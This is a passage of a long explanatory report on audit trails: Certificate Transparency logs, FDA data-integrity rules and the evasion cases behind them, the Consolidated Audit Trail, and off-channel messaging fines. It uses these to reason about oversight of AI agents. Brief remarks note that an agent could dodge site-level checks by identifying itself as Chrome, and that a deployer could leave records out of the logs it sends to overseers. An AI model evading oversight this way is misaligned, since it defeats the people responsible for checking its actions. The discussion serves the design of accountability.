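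Chrome's current rule is similar. Certificates valid for up to 180 days need promises from two logs, and longer-lived ones need three. In both cases, the logs must be run by at least two different operators. Certificates that break the rule "simply fail to validate", according to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, but issuing them isn't misconduct by the authority. A separate Chrome rule now requires authorities to record every public certificate in at least one log, with a deadline of 15 June 2026, according to *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a page by the certificate reseller Certera.

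### The official revision and the static logs

The IETF spent years on a second version. Laurie and colleagues were due to submit it for approval in December 2015 and still intended it as a full standard in July 2017. The IETF published it in December 2021 as RFC 9162, again only as an experiment. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) changed the format of precertificates, the log's data structures and the way servers send promises.

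Almost no one seems to have adopted version 2. By 2021 Chrome and Apple had been enforcing the first version for three years. Switching would have required certificate authorities, logs and browsers to change together, and none of them had much to gain from going first.

Cost was a serious problem for the version 1 logs, though. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, was paying almost a million dollars a year for cloud services. It was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. Readers trying to download whole logs overloaded the databases, and limits on downloads made it slower to find bad certificates. Some important logs also missed their promised deadlines for adding entries, and browsers can stop trusting a log for that.

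In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, suggested a new interface, the Static CT API. Authorities submit certificates as before, but readers download the log as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each, which are cheap to store and copy. The log also adds each certificate before it returns the promise, so it has no deadline to miss. The first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

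Only the logs and their readers had to change. Chrome accepted static logs from March 2025, provided that at least one promise still came from an older log, as *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* explains. This condition gave readers time to update their software. By November 2025 three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the condition. Chrome's current policy no longer includes it.

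MerkleMap, a log-monitoring service, refused to follow the move to static logs, which would have required it to do some of the conversion work itself. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes Let's Encrypt's cost figures and estimates that databases for the older logs should cost no more than $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud. Even if that is right, it is twenty times the figure for the static log.

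In spring 2026 the old and static logs were running side by side. Let's Encrypt had stopped writing to its old logs and had preferred static ones since 27 March. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that other large authorities mostly used logs from Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Stradling (2026) acknowledged in the same discussion that Sectigo was still choosing logs from a list its staff edited by hand. Google (2026) and Cloudflare are testing a replacement called Merkle Tree Certificates, with a conventional certificate as a backup for each test connection.

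### Unread logs, unchecked promises and leaked names

The logs only record certificates, so someone has to read them and recognise one that shouldn't exist. Google watches the logs for its own name, but a small hotel probably doesn't. Symantec issued 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains, which had no owners to watch for them. Specialists fill part of the gap. iVision's *How does Certificate Transparency work* gives the example of Andrew Ayer, whose monitoring service found unauthorised test certificates from the authority Certinomis. Browsers stopped trusting Certinomis in 2019, partly for other reasons.

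Browsers also check less than the design allows. Firefox verifies the signature on each promise but doesn't require proof that the log published the certificate. If the operators of two logs colluded with an attacker, they could sign promises for a certificate and never publish it. A log could also show different trees to different readers. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and other readers to compare signed roots, but left the method to a later document.

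Asking a log for a proof could tell its operator which site someone is visiting, so checking every promise is awkward. As a safeguard, Chrome at first required one promise from a Google log. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* reports that Google began auditing promises in March 2021 and dropped that requirement a year later. Keeler described privacy-preserving audits in Firefox as future work, and agreed with much of Eric Rescorla's criticism that the system is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides in practice. Rescorla also objected to identifying web crawlers. His criticism of the system's complexity seems fair, but even an unchecked promise is better than what Google had in 2011, when an attacker needed to compromise only one authority and no log.

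Publishing certificates can also expose private information. Anyone who reads the log can learn a project's name from a certificate for `secret-project.airline.example`. Google rejected proposals to hide names because attackers and dishonest authorities could hide theirs as well. It suggests using certificates that cover all subdomains, or private ones that only a company's own computers trust. DigiCert used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs, but ended this on 1 June 2026. The problem would be much worse for agents, since burglars could use a public log of the Lisbon trip to learn when Maria is away.

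### Who could play the browser's part for agents?

Google succeeded for reasons beyond Chrome's market share. Chrome receives a certificate at the start of every secure connection and can check the promise immediately. A site can't avoid the check by pretending to be something else, because it needs a certificate to open the connection. Certificate authorities, which already depended on browsers to trust them, did most of the work. Google also had a direct interest in the records, since both DigiNotar and Symantec had issued false certificates in its name.

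Enforcement also takes continuous maintenance. Google sends Chrome a new list of accepted logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that hasn't received one for 70 days stops enforcing the rule, since it might otherwise reject good certificates from new logs. Other apps copied Google's list, but Google has frozen the version they use, and DigiCert warned that some of them could start to break in July 2026.

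No company seems to have the same power over agents. App stores can reject an app that lacks a recording feature, but they inspect software before it runs, and an agent on a company's server may never pass through a store. Model providers are better placed because they handle every request to their models and can cut off a customer. But they don't necessarily see what the customer's software does with the answer, and a deployer can switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. Cutting off customers would also lose the providers revenue.

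Large websites can refuse an action just before it happens. An airline could require a signed request and a receipt from a log before selling a seat through its booking interface, and Cloudflare could apply such a rule across many sites. But an agent could avoid this rule by using the public website and identifying itself as Chrome, just as it could avoid a ban on its name.

Payment networks probably come closest to having the browsers' power to enforce a standard, at least for purchases. They can decline a card payment before it goes through, and most shops can't easily do without them. They could require evidence that the user approved the purchase, although a purchase looks the same to them whether the user or an agent types in the card number. A network might therefore do better to start as Chrome did, by giving those who comply a small advantage, such as better terms in a dispute over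 a purchase with a logged approval. This would do nothing about an agent that sends an email or deletes a file, because those actions involve no payment.

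## Audit trails in drug manufacturing

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may visit a drug factory only once every few years, whereas a browser can check a website's certificate every time it connects. The FDA therefore depends heavily on the factory's own records. If an inspector arrives in May and asks how a batch tested the previous September, the main evidence is what the laboratory recorded at the time. The laboratory usually belongs to the company, which loses money when a batch fails.

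Tampering with paper records tends to leave marks. An analyst who changes a figure in a bound notebook has to cross out the old one, and a torn-out page leaves a gap in the page numbers. On a computer, the analyst can overwrite a figure without leaving a trace. In 1991, drug companies asked the FDA how they could keep their records without paper, and the agency wanted electronic records to be as trustworthy as paper ones. The resulting regulation, part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), took effect in August 1997.

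### What Part 11 requires

Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Other regulations, known as predicate rules, determine which records a company has to keep. One of them requires laboratories to keep complete data from all their tests.

Section 11.10 lists the controls a company needs, such as limiting access to authorised people and being able to give inspectors complete copies. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), paragraph (e) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA review and copy it.

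Suppose an analyst measures an impurity at 0.14% and later changes the result to 0.09%. The trail might look like this:

```
2026-10-11 14:02:10  mgarcia  create  impurity = 0.14%
2026-10-11 14:31:55  mgarcia  modify  impurity: 0.14% -> 0.09%
```

The computer writes both lines, so the analyst can't forget the second one or add it a week later. Paragraph (e) doesn't require a reason for the change, so a reviewer who sees these lines would have to ask for one.

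Part 11 describes what an audit trail must do and, unlike syslog or OpenTelemetry, leaves the format to whoever makes the software. This is probably one reason the wording has lasted. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations, still has the same requirement for time-stamped trails. The drawback is that every manufacturer's trail looks different, and an inspector may need the company's own software to read it.

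The audit trail is also independent only of the analyst, not of the company. Section 11.10 applies to "closed" systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control who has access. The company therefore runs the system that is supposed to check it, as with the mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example.

### Why the FDA narrowed its enforcement in 2003

Part 11 turned out to be expensive to follow. It potentially applied to every computer that held a required record, including laboratory instruments that could not produce an audit trail. Companies had to upgrade or replace these systems and then document tests showing that the new ones worked as intended, a process called validation.

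In its 2003 guidance *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the FDA acknowledges complaints that broad readings of the rule would raise costs far beyond what anyone had expected when the agency drafted it. Critics also thought the rule discouraged new technology without doing much for public health. The guidance gives no cost figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the complaint was justified. The trade magazine PharmTech reported that many people in the industry welcomed the FDA's new approach and expected a much lighter burden.

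In February 2003 the FDA (2003) announced that it would re-examine Part 11 and not enforce some of its requirements in the meantime. The final guidance, published that August, included audit trails among those requirements. A company could decide whether it needed a trail by checking the predicate rules and documenting a risk assessment. The FDA also interpreted the scope of Part 11 more narrowly, so the rule generally didn't apply if staff used a computer only to print records and then relied on the paper.

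That exception suited typed forms better than laboratory instruments. Many instruments produce a data file that an analyst can reprocess with different settings, and a printout shows only the version the analyst chose to print.

The predicate rules remained in force, however, and the FDA relied mostly on them in later enforcement. According to *Data Governance and Data Integrity Warning Letters 2017* (2018), published by the industry consortium Rx-360, the FDA's warning letters rarely if ever cite Part 11, because almost all the failures also break a predicate rule. For example, an analyst who deletes a failed test has broken the rule on complete data, whatever the software can do. The broad duty to keep everything therefore seems to have mattered more than the detailed rule about how a computer should record changes.

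### The 2018 guidance

The FDA returned to the subject after its inspectors found more and more unreliable data. Its *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the rules on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) apply to computer records. It still describes the re-examination of Part 11 as pending, fifteen years after the agency announced it. The guidance isn't binding, but it cites the binding rules behind many of its answers. Its "should" marks a recommendation, much like SHOULD in an internet standard.

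The guidance defines an audit trail as a record that allows someone to reconstruct how another record was created, changed or deleted. For a typical laboratory test, the trail includes the user's name, the date and time, the settings and the details of any reprocessing. The laboratory should also document why it reprocessed the data.

The most important addition is that whoever reviews a record should also review the audit trail of changes to it. For production and control records, the quality unit, which decides whether a batch may go on sale, must review and approve both. The FDA compares reviewing the trail to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form.

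If the rules require a company to review a record before releasing a batch, the company must also review the record's audit trail by then. If the rules set no schedule, the company should choose one based on the risk to the product. For example, logs of an instrument's operating status may need less frequent review than changes to test results.

Several other answers deal with ways around a trail:

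- The system administrator, who can alter files and settings, should be independent of the people responsible for the records.
- Staff may not share a login to change data, because the trail would then show the account and not the person.
- Software should save data after each step. If it saved only at the end of a series of tests, an analyst could discard a bad result before any record existed.
- A printout can't replace a data file that an analyst could reprocess. This limits the use of the 2003 exception for paper.

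The guidance also describes an older way to detect missing records, in which a company issues numbered blank forms and later accounts for every one, including spoiled forms. Syslog's optional sequence numbers work similarly, but a company can evade both methods by doing work that is never assigned a number.

### How four laboratories got around their controls

Most of the cases below involve high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), a standard way to test a drug's purity. An analyst injects a sample into the instrument, which separates its components and draws a graph with a peak for each. The software calculates the area under each peak, a step called integration, to estimate how much of that component is present. An unexpected peak may be an impurity.

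The FDA inspected the four companies, all makers of active drug ingredients, in 2016 and sent them warning letters in early 2017. In a warning letter, the FDA describes serious violations and asks the company to correct them.

The audit trail at Chongqing Pharma Research Institute in China was on and working. Before testing a batch, the laboratory had to inject a standard solution six times to check that the instrument gave consistent results. On 5 January 2016 it made seven injections. The FDA's *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017) reports that investigators found in the trail that someone had permanently deleted the seventh from the instrument's computer. An analyst explained that the laboratory routinely made extra injections and deleted the undesirable ones. The laboratory also retested products until they passed and recorded only the passing results in its logbooks.

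The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". Suppose a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any single test because of random error. The chance that it passes at least one of seven tests is

1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 0.79,

or about 79%. If the laboratory reports only that one pass, its number is genuine and the report is still misleading.

Jinan Jinda, another Chinese company, did something similar. Its audit trail showed seven injections over two days in July 2015. Staff permanently deleted the first five, then renamed the last two and reported them as meeting the specification. A written company rule, effective from 9 May 2016, limited full administrator rights to information technology staff. Three weeks later, investigators found that the quality control manager and deputy still had those rights on every system and could switch off the audit trails. According to the FDA's *Jinan Jinda Pharmaceutical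 Chemistry Co., Ltd* (2017), an analyst had also deleted more than seven months of audit trails from another instrument.

In a separate test at Jinan Jinda, an unknown impurity appeared in two samples. The laboratory rescaled the graph so that the impurity's peak was no longer visible and set the software to leave the peak out of the calculation. These changes could leave the original data intact, so a reviewer would have to check the settings as well as the result.

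Qinhuangdao Zizhu, also in China, had audit trail software on all its HPLC systems but had disabled it on seven of them. Its analysts shared a login that let them change the computer's clock, rename files and delete results. The FDA's *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co* (2017) describes how the analysts set the clock back, repeated tests and reported only the passing results. The original results were gone by the time of the inspection. Investigators noticed the clock changes in the audit trail data, presumably from systems where it was still enabled, and the analysts admitted making them.

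Setting back the clock can falsify a time-stamped trail because the trail records whatever time the clock shows. A repeat test can then appear to date from when the original should have taken place. A reader can detect this only if the trail records changes to the clock or keeps its entries in the order they were made, so that the timestamps visibly jump backwards.

Qinhuangdao's quality department missed problems and also contributed to them. Investigators found a production record with sticky notes from quality assurance telling operators to fill in missing weights and volumes. Filling them in would have made the record look better than leaving the gaps.

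At Divi's Laboratories in India, the audit trails on some systems were switched on only the day before an FDA inspection, and the quality unit had no procedure for reviewing them. Investigators asked for the trails from all the chromatography systems that tested drugs for the US market, and the company gave them Excel spreadsheets. The FDA's *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (2017) notes that the spreadsheets had some highlighted cells, inconsistent date formats and missing timestamps, which showed that they weren't the original trails. When investigators asked again for the originals, the company said it couldn't provide them. Investigators also found at least one requested record shredded in the trash.

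Under US law, a company that refuses or limits an inspection makes its drugs "adulterated", and the FDA can act on that even if it finds nothing wrong with the drugs themselves. The investigators therefore didn't have to prove what the missing trails contained. Withholding a record is itself a violation, so a company can't safely hide a bad record by refusing to produce it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, by contrast, a lost log left the question about the third email open.

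These cases are a biased sample, since they include only companies that got caught. All four left evidence in an audit trail, in an export, or with an employee willing to talk. A laboratory that switched off every audit trail years ago, kept its clocks accurate, and told its staff what to say would be much harder to catch.

### Having a trail, protecting it and reading it

Chongqing and Jinan Jinda both had audit trails that recorded the deletions, but nobody at either company seems to have acted on them before an inspector did. Jinan Jinda promised to buy new instruments and upgrade its software, and the FDA replied that this would be effective only if the quality unit reviewed the trails before releasing each batch. Barbara Unger, a consultant who audits drug companies, similarly warns in *An Analysis Of 2018 FDA Warning Letters Citing Data Integrity Failures* (2019) that it isn't enough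 to buy software that the supplier calls Part 11 compliant.

It's easy to see why a company would set up an audit trail but neglect to protect or read it. A company can set one up by buying software and switching it on. To protect the trail, it has to take power away from people who may be senior, as Jinan Jinda's managers were. Reading the trail takes staff time for as long as the laboratory operates, and the reader may find something that stops a profitable batch from going on sale.

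Reading an audit trail is also a lot of work. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*, a report from a training provider for the industry, describes a trail at the Czech company Interpharm Praha with about 9,000 entries, more than 5,000 of which recorded deletions, manual changes to peak areas and similar actions. Manual integration can be legitimate, so a reviewer can't treat every such entry as fraud. But when such entries make up more than half of the trail, even a quick look should raise questions.

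The FDA's *Adamson Analytical Laboratories Inc* (2021) rejects a laboratory's plan to review only a subset of its audit trails for future analyses, because the required review before batch release includes the trail data. Sampling audit trails would have the same weakness as sampling traces. An agent's deployer would have far more records to review than a drug laboratory. Software could review some of them, for example by flagging every deletion that follows a failed check, but a person would still have to decide what to do about the flags.

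The EU is revising its rules along these lines. Annex 11 to its guide to good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, companies should consider an audit trail based on a risk assessment and review it regularly. The European Commission published a much longer draft in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October 2025. The 2011 text applies until a final version takes effect.

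Under the draft, companies would have to keep audit trails switched on, and no user could edit them. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing or testing could change a trail's settings or the system's clock, and each change would create an entry. These rules would have made Qinhuangdao's clock manipulation and Jinan Jinda's administrator accounts clear violations, but they wouldn't stop a company from telling its administrator to ignore misconduct.

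### How common the problem is

Unger counted the warning letters that mention data integrity, which covers missing paper records and discarded data as well as audit trails. There were four to six a year from 2008 to 2013, then 10 in 2014, 15 in 2015, 41 in 2016, 56 in 2017 and 42 in 2018. The increase probably happened because the FDA looked harder and its investigators learned to ask for audit trails, not because laboratories became ten times less honest within a few years.

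The shares depend heavily on who counts them. The table compares three sets of figures. The first is Unger's. Maan Abduldayem, an FDA official, gave the second at a conference, and the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported it in *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*. The third comes from *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025). Both Unger and the FDA left out compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. US fiscal years (FY) run from October to September.

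| Period | Who counted | Letters | Share citing data integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unger | 85 | 49% |
| FY2019 | Unger | 111 | 47% |
| FY2019 | FDA official, in RAPS | 99 | 32% |
| FY2020 | FDA official, in RAPS | 81 | 30% |
| FY2021 | FDA official, in RAPS | 82 | 6% |
| FY2021 | Unger, in RAPS | 42 | 65% |
| 1 January to 9 December 2025 | Pazhayattil and colleagues | 85 | 15% |

For FY2021, one count puts the share of warning letters with data integrity problems at 6% and the other puts it at 65%. The two evidently covered different sets of letters and may also have defined a data integrity problem differently. *U.S. Sites Play Surprise Starring Role In FDA's Drug GMP Warning Letter* (Unger, 2020) reports that Unger's share for all letters peaked at almost 80% in FY2016. Unger sells data integrity audits and so has an interest in the subject, but lists the 2018 letters by company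 and date, so others can check that count.

The 2025 figure isn't evidence that companies have reformed. Pazhayattil and colleagues counted only letters to makers of finished drug products, while the four cases above all involved ingredient makers. The mix of companies has also changed. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) reports that 61 of the 135 inspection-based letters it analysed concerned over-the-counter products such as hand sanitizer and sunscreen. Another 167 letters that year didn't come from an inspection, and most of those followed a review of a website, label or advertisement. If the FDA sent more letters of this kind, a share calculated from all letters would fall even if manufacturers hadn't changed their practices.

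In 2024 an FDA official still called data integrity the biggest issue that investigators identify (Craven, 2024, *Data integrity is 'biggest issue' for drug, API firms during inspections*). In April 2026 the FDA again asked a company which of its systems had working audit trails and which staff had administrator privileges (*Ava Inc*, 2026).

The FY2021 drop in letters citing data integrity is more informative than the long-term trend. During the pandemic, the FDA replaced many visits with requests for records and tests of samples. In FY2020, 97.5% of its letters followed an on-site inspection, but in FY2021 only 26.8% did. Letters citing data integrity fell from 24 to 5, which Abduldayem attributed to the lack of visits. If all five were among the roughly 22 letters that followed an inspection, they would make up 23% of that group, fairly close to the 30% of the year before, so most of the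 drop seems to reflect reduced detection.

Inspectors on site can open the original software, question an analyst and look in the bins. *FDA Warning Letter* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which an investigator at an Indian contract laboratory found two garbage bags of torn analytical records, while the official records of one study contained only handwritten values. A remote reviewer who received only the official records would not have seen the torn ones. Similarly, someone who oversees an agent's deployer remotely, using only the logs the deployer sends, would not see any records the deployer left out.

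### What the FDA can do about it

The FDA has strong powers over foreign drug makers because it can stop their products at the border. It put Qinhuangdao and Divi's on an import alert in March 2017, which let it refuse their shipments. It can also withhold approval of new drugs that use a company's ingredients. The FDA can shut out a supplier that doesn't meet its conditions, as Chrome can, but unlike Chrome it has to send people to check.

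The power is weaker when buyers have no other supplier. Qinhuangdao made levonorgestrel, a hormone used in contraceptives. RAPS reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had received no complaints about the ingredient's quality and let procurement agencies keep buying products made with it while the WHO looked for other suppliers. The FDA's letters also ask companies to contact its drug shortages staff before they do anything that could disrupt supply. If an airline or payment network came to depend on one company's agents for much of its business, it might be just as reluctant to reject them over bad records.

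## Trading records and off-channel messages in US finance

An order to buy shares usually passes through several firms that each record it, whereas a drug laboratory may be the only party with a record of its tests. US brokers and stock exchanges send their records to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which checks whether records of the same order match. A separate rule, 17a-4, requires brokers to keep their business messages, but for years many of their staff sent such messages over WhatsApp and the firms kept no copies.

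### The flash crash and the long delay

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and its derivatives counterpart did not publish their full account until 30 September. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, later told the SEC in a letter that the existing data had been insufficient to "accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" that day's order books (FINRA (2026)).

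The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes several sources that regulators already had. For decades they sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. The electronic version, still called "blue sheets", covers completed trades but not changed or cancelled orders. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options followed legal settlements in 1996 and 2000. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because they used different formats and often had no common field for matching records.

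The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, only 20 days after the crash, so it had probably already been preparing the idea. It adopted the proposal as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together and submit a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for brokers and banks, says the whole effort took almost 14 years. Some delay was likely because competing exchanges had to agree on a system and pay for it.

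### Following one order

Suppose Maria asks Broker A to buy 100 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. In simplified form, CAT would receive these six reports:

| Time | Who reports | Event | Own order number | Number shared with the next firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the order | A17 | |
| 10:00:00.012 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A17 | R1 |
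| 10:00:00.015 | Broker B | Accepts it | B42 | R1 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | B42 | R2 |
| 10:00:00.021 | Exchange | Accepts it | X9 | R2 |
| 10:00:00.024 | Exchange | Carries out the trade | X9 | |

The database uses A17 to join Broker A's two reports, R1 to join Broker A to Broker B, and so on. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". Once the chain is complete, CAT gives all six records a common order ID. An OpenTelemetry trace ID has to travel with the request through every program, but in CAT each firm only has to agree on a number with its immediate neighbour, and no firm sees the whole chain.

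The links also help when clocks disagree. If each firm's clock may be 50 milliseconds off, two clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and Broker B could appear to accept the order before Broker A sent it. R1 still shows which event came first. In November 2026, the SEC proposed putting this 50-millisecond limit for most clocks in a federal rule. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronization logs for at least three years. These logs would make it harder to set a clock back unnoticed, as analysts at one drug company did.

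If Broker B fails to report that it accepted the order, Broker A's record has nothing to link to, and CAT flags an error. CAT therefore has the kind of second record that Zhao and colleagues wanted for agents, supplied by another company. Two firms could hide an order that passed between them only if both left it out or falsified it. The check doesn't work for an order that never leaves Broker A.

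### How the error rate fell

CAT automatically checks every record, first for lateness or bad form, then for broken links within a firm, between firms, and between a firm and an exchange. It also tries to match reports of trades made away from the exchanges. Firms have until the third day after the trade to make corrections, and regulators get the corrected data at 8 a.m. on the fifth day.

The organisers introduced the checks in stages. For shares, they began counting late and malformed records on 22 June 2020 and broken links within a firm on 27 July. Brokers could try the check on links between firms in a test system from 27 July and see their results on live data from 10 August, but failures didn't count against them until 26 October. The CAT NMS Plan's *Checkpoint* (2020), a presentation by the body that runs the system, shows why brokers needed the time. Six days before the deadline,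 8.1% of the share orders that firms reported sending to each other had no match, as did 11.2% of those they reported receiving. The unmatched rate for links to exchanges was 22.2%.

Each firm also began to receive a monthly report card, which the CAT NMS Plan's *Compliance Report Card* (2020) describes. The card compares the firm's error rate with those of its peer group and the whole industry. Only users with access to the reporting portal can see the cards, but the industry's overall rates are public. The 2020 rates below come from the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Implementation Update* (2020), and the 2026 rates come from the April, July and August issues of its *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026).

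| Period | Error rate, shares | Error rate, options |
|---|---|---|
| Around September 2020 | 1.73% | 3.35% |
| March 2026 | 0.46% | 0.14% |
| June 2026 | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| July 2026 | 0.09% | 0.05% |

The improvement is larger than it looks because the 2020 rates didn't include links between firms. By 11 March 2026, 0.02% of the share orders reported as sent to another firm initially lacked a match, as did 0.08% of those reported as received.

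Error rates can still rise sharply on a single day. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) gives an initial error rate for shares of 1.05% on 18 February 2026, compared with 0.009% the next day. Most of the errors on 18 February were late records. Corrections cut the share of received orders without a match from 1.53% to 0.03%, but the overall error rate fell only to 0.87%, because correcting a late record doesn't change when it was submitted.

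Even a low error rate leaves many errors to fix. FTF News quotes Joshua Beaton of Morgan Stanley, who points out that a firm with 100 million records a day and a 1% error rate has a million records to repair by the third day. Across the industry, an error rate of 0.02% on 11 March 2026 meant about 15 million faulty share records.

Firms had a practical reason to reduce their errors. In 2020 they were reporting to both CAT and the older audit trail for shares, and closing the old one would halve their reporting work, according to A-Team Insight. The SEC approved FINRA's condition for closing it, which was that errors in five categories generally had to stay at or below 5% before correction and 2% afterwards for at least 180 days. FINRA retired the old system on 1 September 2021, so that incentive can't explain the progress since then. The public figures also don't separate the effect of the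 report cards from that of better software, practice or fear of a fine.

The error rate also misses some reporting mistakes. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Compliance Report Card Glossary January 2021* (2021) defines it as a firm's errors divided by the records that CAT processed, so an order the firm never reported counts in neither number unless another firm's record exposes it. A correctly formatted record with the wrong price may also pass. FINRA therefore recommends that firms compare what they sent to CAT with their own order and trade records, whatever their error rate.

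### Adding and removing fields

CAT's organisers can change the format for everyone because a single collector receives all the reports. When a new options exchange, MX2, was about to open, they published its code on 30 April 2026, let firms test it from 3 August and set 14 September as the date to start using it in live reports. This kind of schedule avoids the competing private names that syslog users had to translate, but every firm has to follow it.

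The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is phasing out the fields for customers' names and addresses in two steps. From 27 July 2026 the fields were optional, and CAT ignored anything firms put in them. From 7 December 2026 it is due to reject any report that still includes them. Firms with old software therefore had more than four months to adapt, and firms that updated early didn't get errors for leaving the fields out.

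### Customer data and privacy

Under the original plan, CAT would have held customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers alongside their trades. Critics objected that the government would be able to watch the investments of people it didn't suspect of anything, and that the database would attract hackers. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened the objection.

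The SEC gradually relaxed the requirement to collect customers' personal data. In 2020 it exempted the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it added an exemption for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US. In January 2026 it made both exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the data they already had. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAIS Report Card Webinar* (2025) shows that the error rate for customer records had been falling, from 1.17% in August 2024 to 0.85% in January 2025.

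CAT still gives each customer a code, so an investigator can follow one person's orders across several brokers without knowing who they are. To get the name, the investigator has to ask the brokers, mainly through the electronic blue sheets, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. This adds work to every investigation that needs a name, but a thief who copied the database would get codes instead of names. The codes don't fully answer the surveillance objection, because the government still receives everyone's trades.

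### Who pays

In 2016 the SEC estimated that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after several rounds of cuts, was about $156 million. The main problem was volume, since the plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year and CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. The cost per million records was lower than planned, at about $1.60 (the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume) compared with $3.80 in the original estimate.

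The exchanges wanted to save money by no longer reprocessing records that arrived after the morning of the fourth day. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* reports that the SEC refused because savings of $1.5 to $2 million didn't justify the risk to data quality. CAT will instead link late records once a quarter.

There was a separate dispute over who should pay. The SEC's 2023 funding model let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the model down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC hadn't adequately justified this provision. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which the SEC approved in March 2026. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third. Opponents challenged this model in the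 same court within days.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the audit trail database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same data. SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel had all supported funding from Congress, which would spare them the bills they now get. Still, the change would put the cost on the regulator that decides how much data to demand. It would also expose the audit trail to budget cuts. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

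### Messages on personal phones

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the business messages they send and receive for at least three years. Banks archived company email and chat automatically, and they generally banned staff from doing business on other apps. Staff used other apps anyway because texting was quick and clients liked it. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications. A trader's WhatsApp messages never entered the official record, so the trader didn't have to tamper with it, unlike the laboratory analysts who deleted test results.

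The first large case was against J.P. Morgan Securities in December 2021. The SEC found that employees had used text messages, WhatsApp and private email for business from at least January 2018 to November 2020, so the practice predated the pandemic. They included managing directors and other supervisors responsible for enforcing the bank's ban on it. The SEC discovered the problem during another investigation, when it obtained messages from a third party who had corresponded with the bank's employees. The bank hadn't produced those messages, and its archive could not have shown that they were missing.

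The SEC then asked other firms to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff, including senior bankers. It found the same practice at one firm after another. The table shows some of the settlements.

| Date | Firms | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | about $393 million |
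| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million |

By January 2025 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, added more than $1 billion.

Critics considered these fines excessive because most of the cases involved no allegation that the missing messages concealed fraud or cost investors money. In September 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called for a different approach. They doubted that even a firm that tried hard to comply could meet the SEC's standard, because no employer can fully control what thousands of people type on their own phones.

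They have a point about perfect compliance. But the lack of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none, since the messages that might have proved it were missing from the archives. If losing a record costs a firm much less than producing a damaging one, the firm has little reason to look for its missing messages. The SEC did give firms a reason to come forward in September 2024, when it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own violations. Uyeda became the SEC's acting chairman a week after the January 2025 settlements, and the campaign of mass settlements appears to have ended with them.

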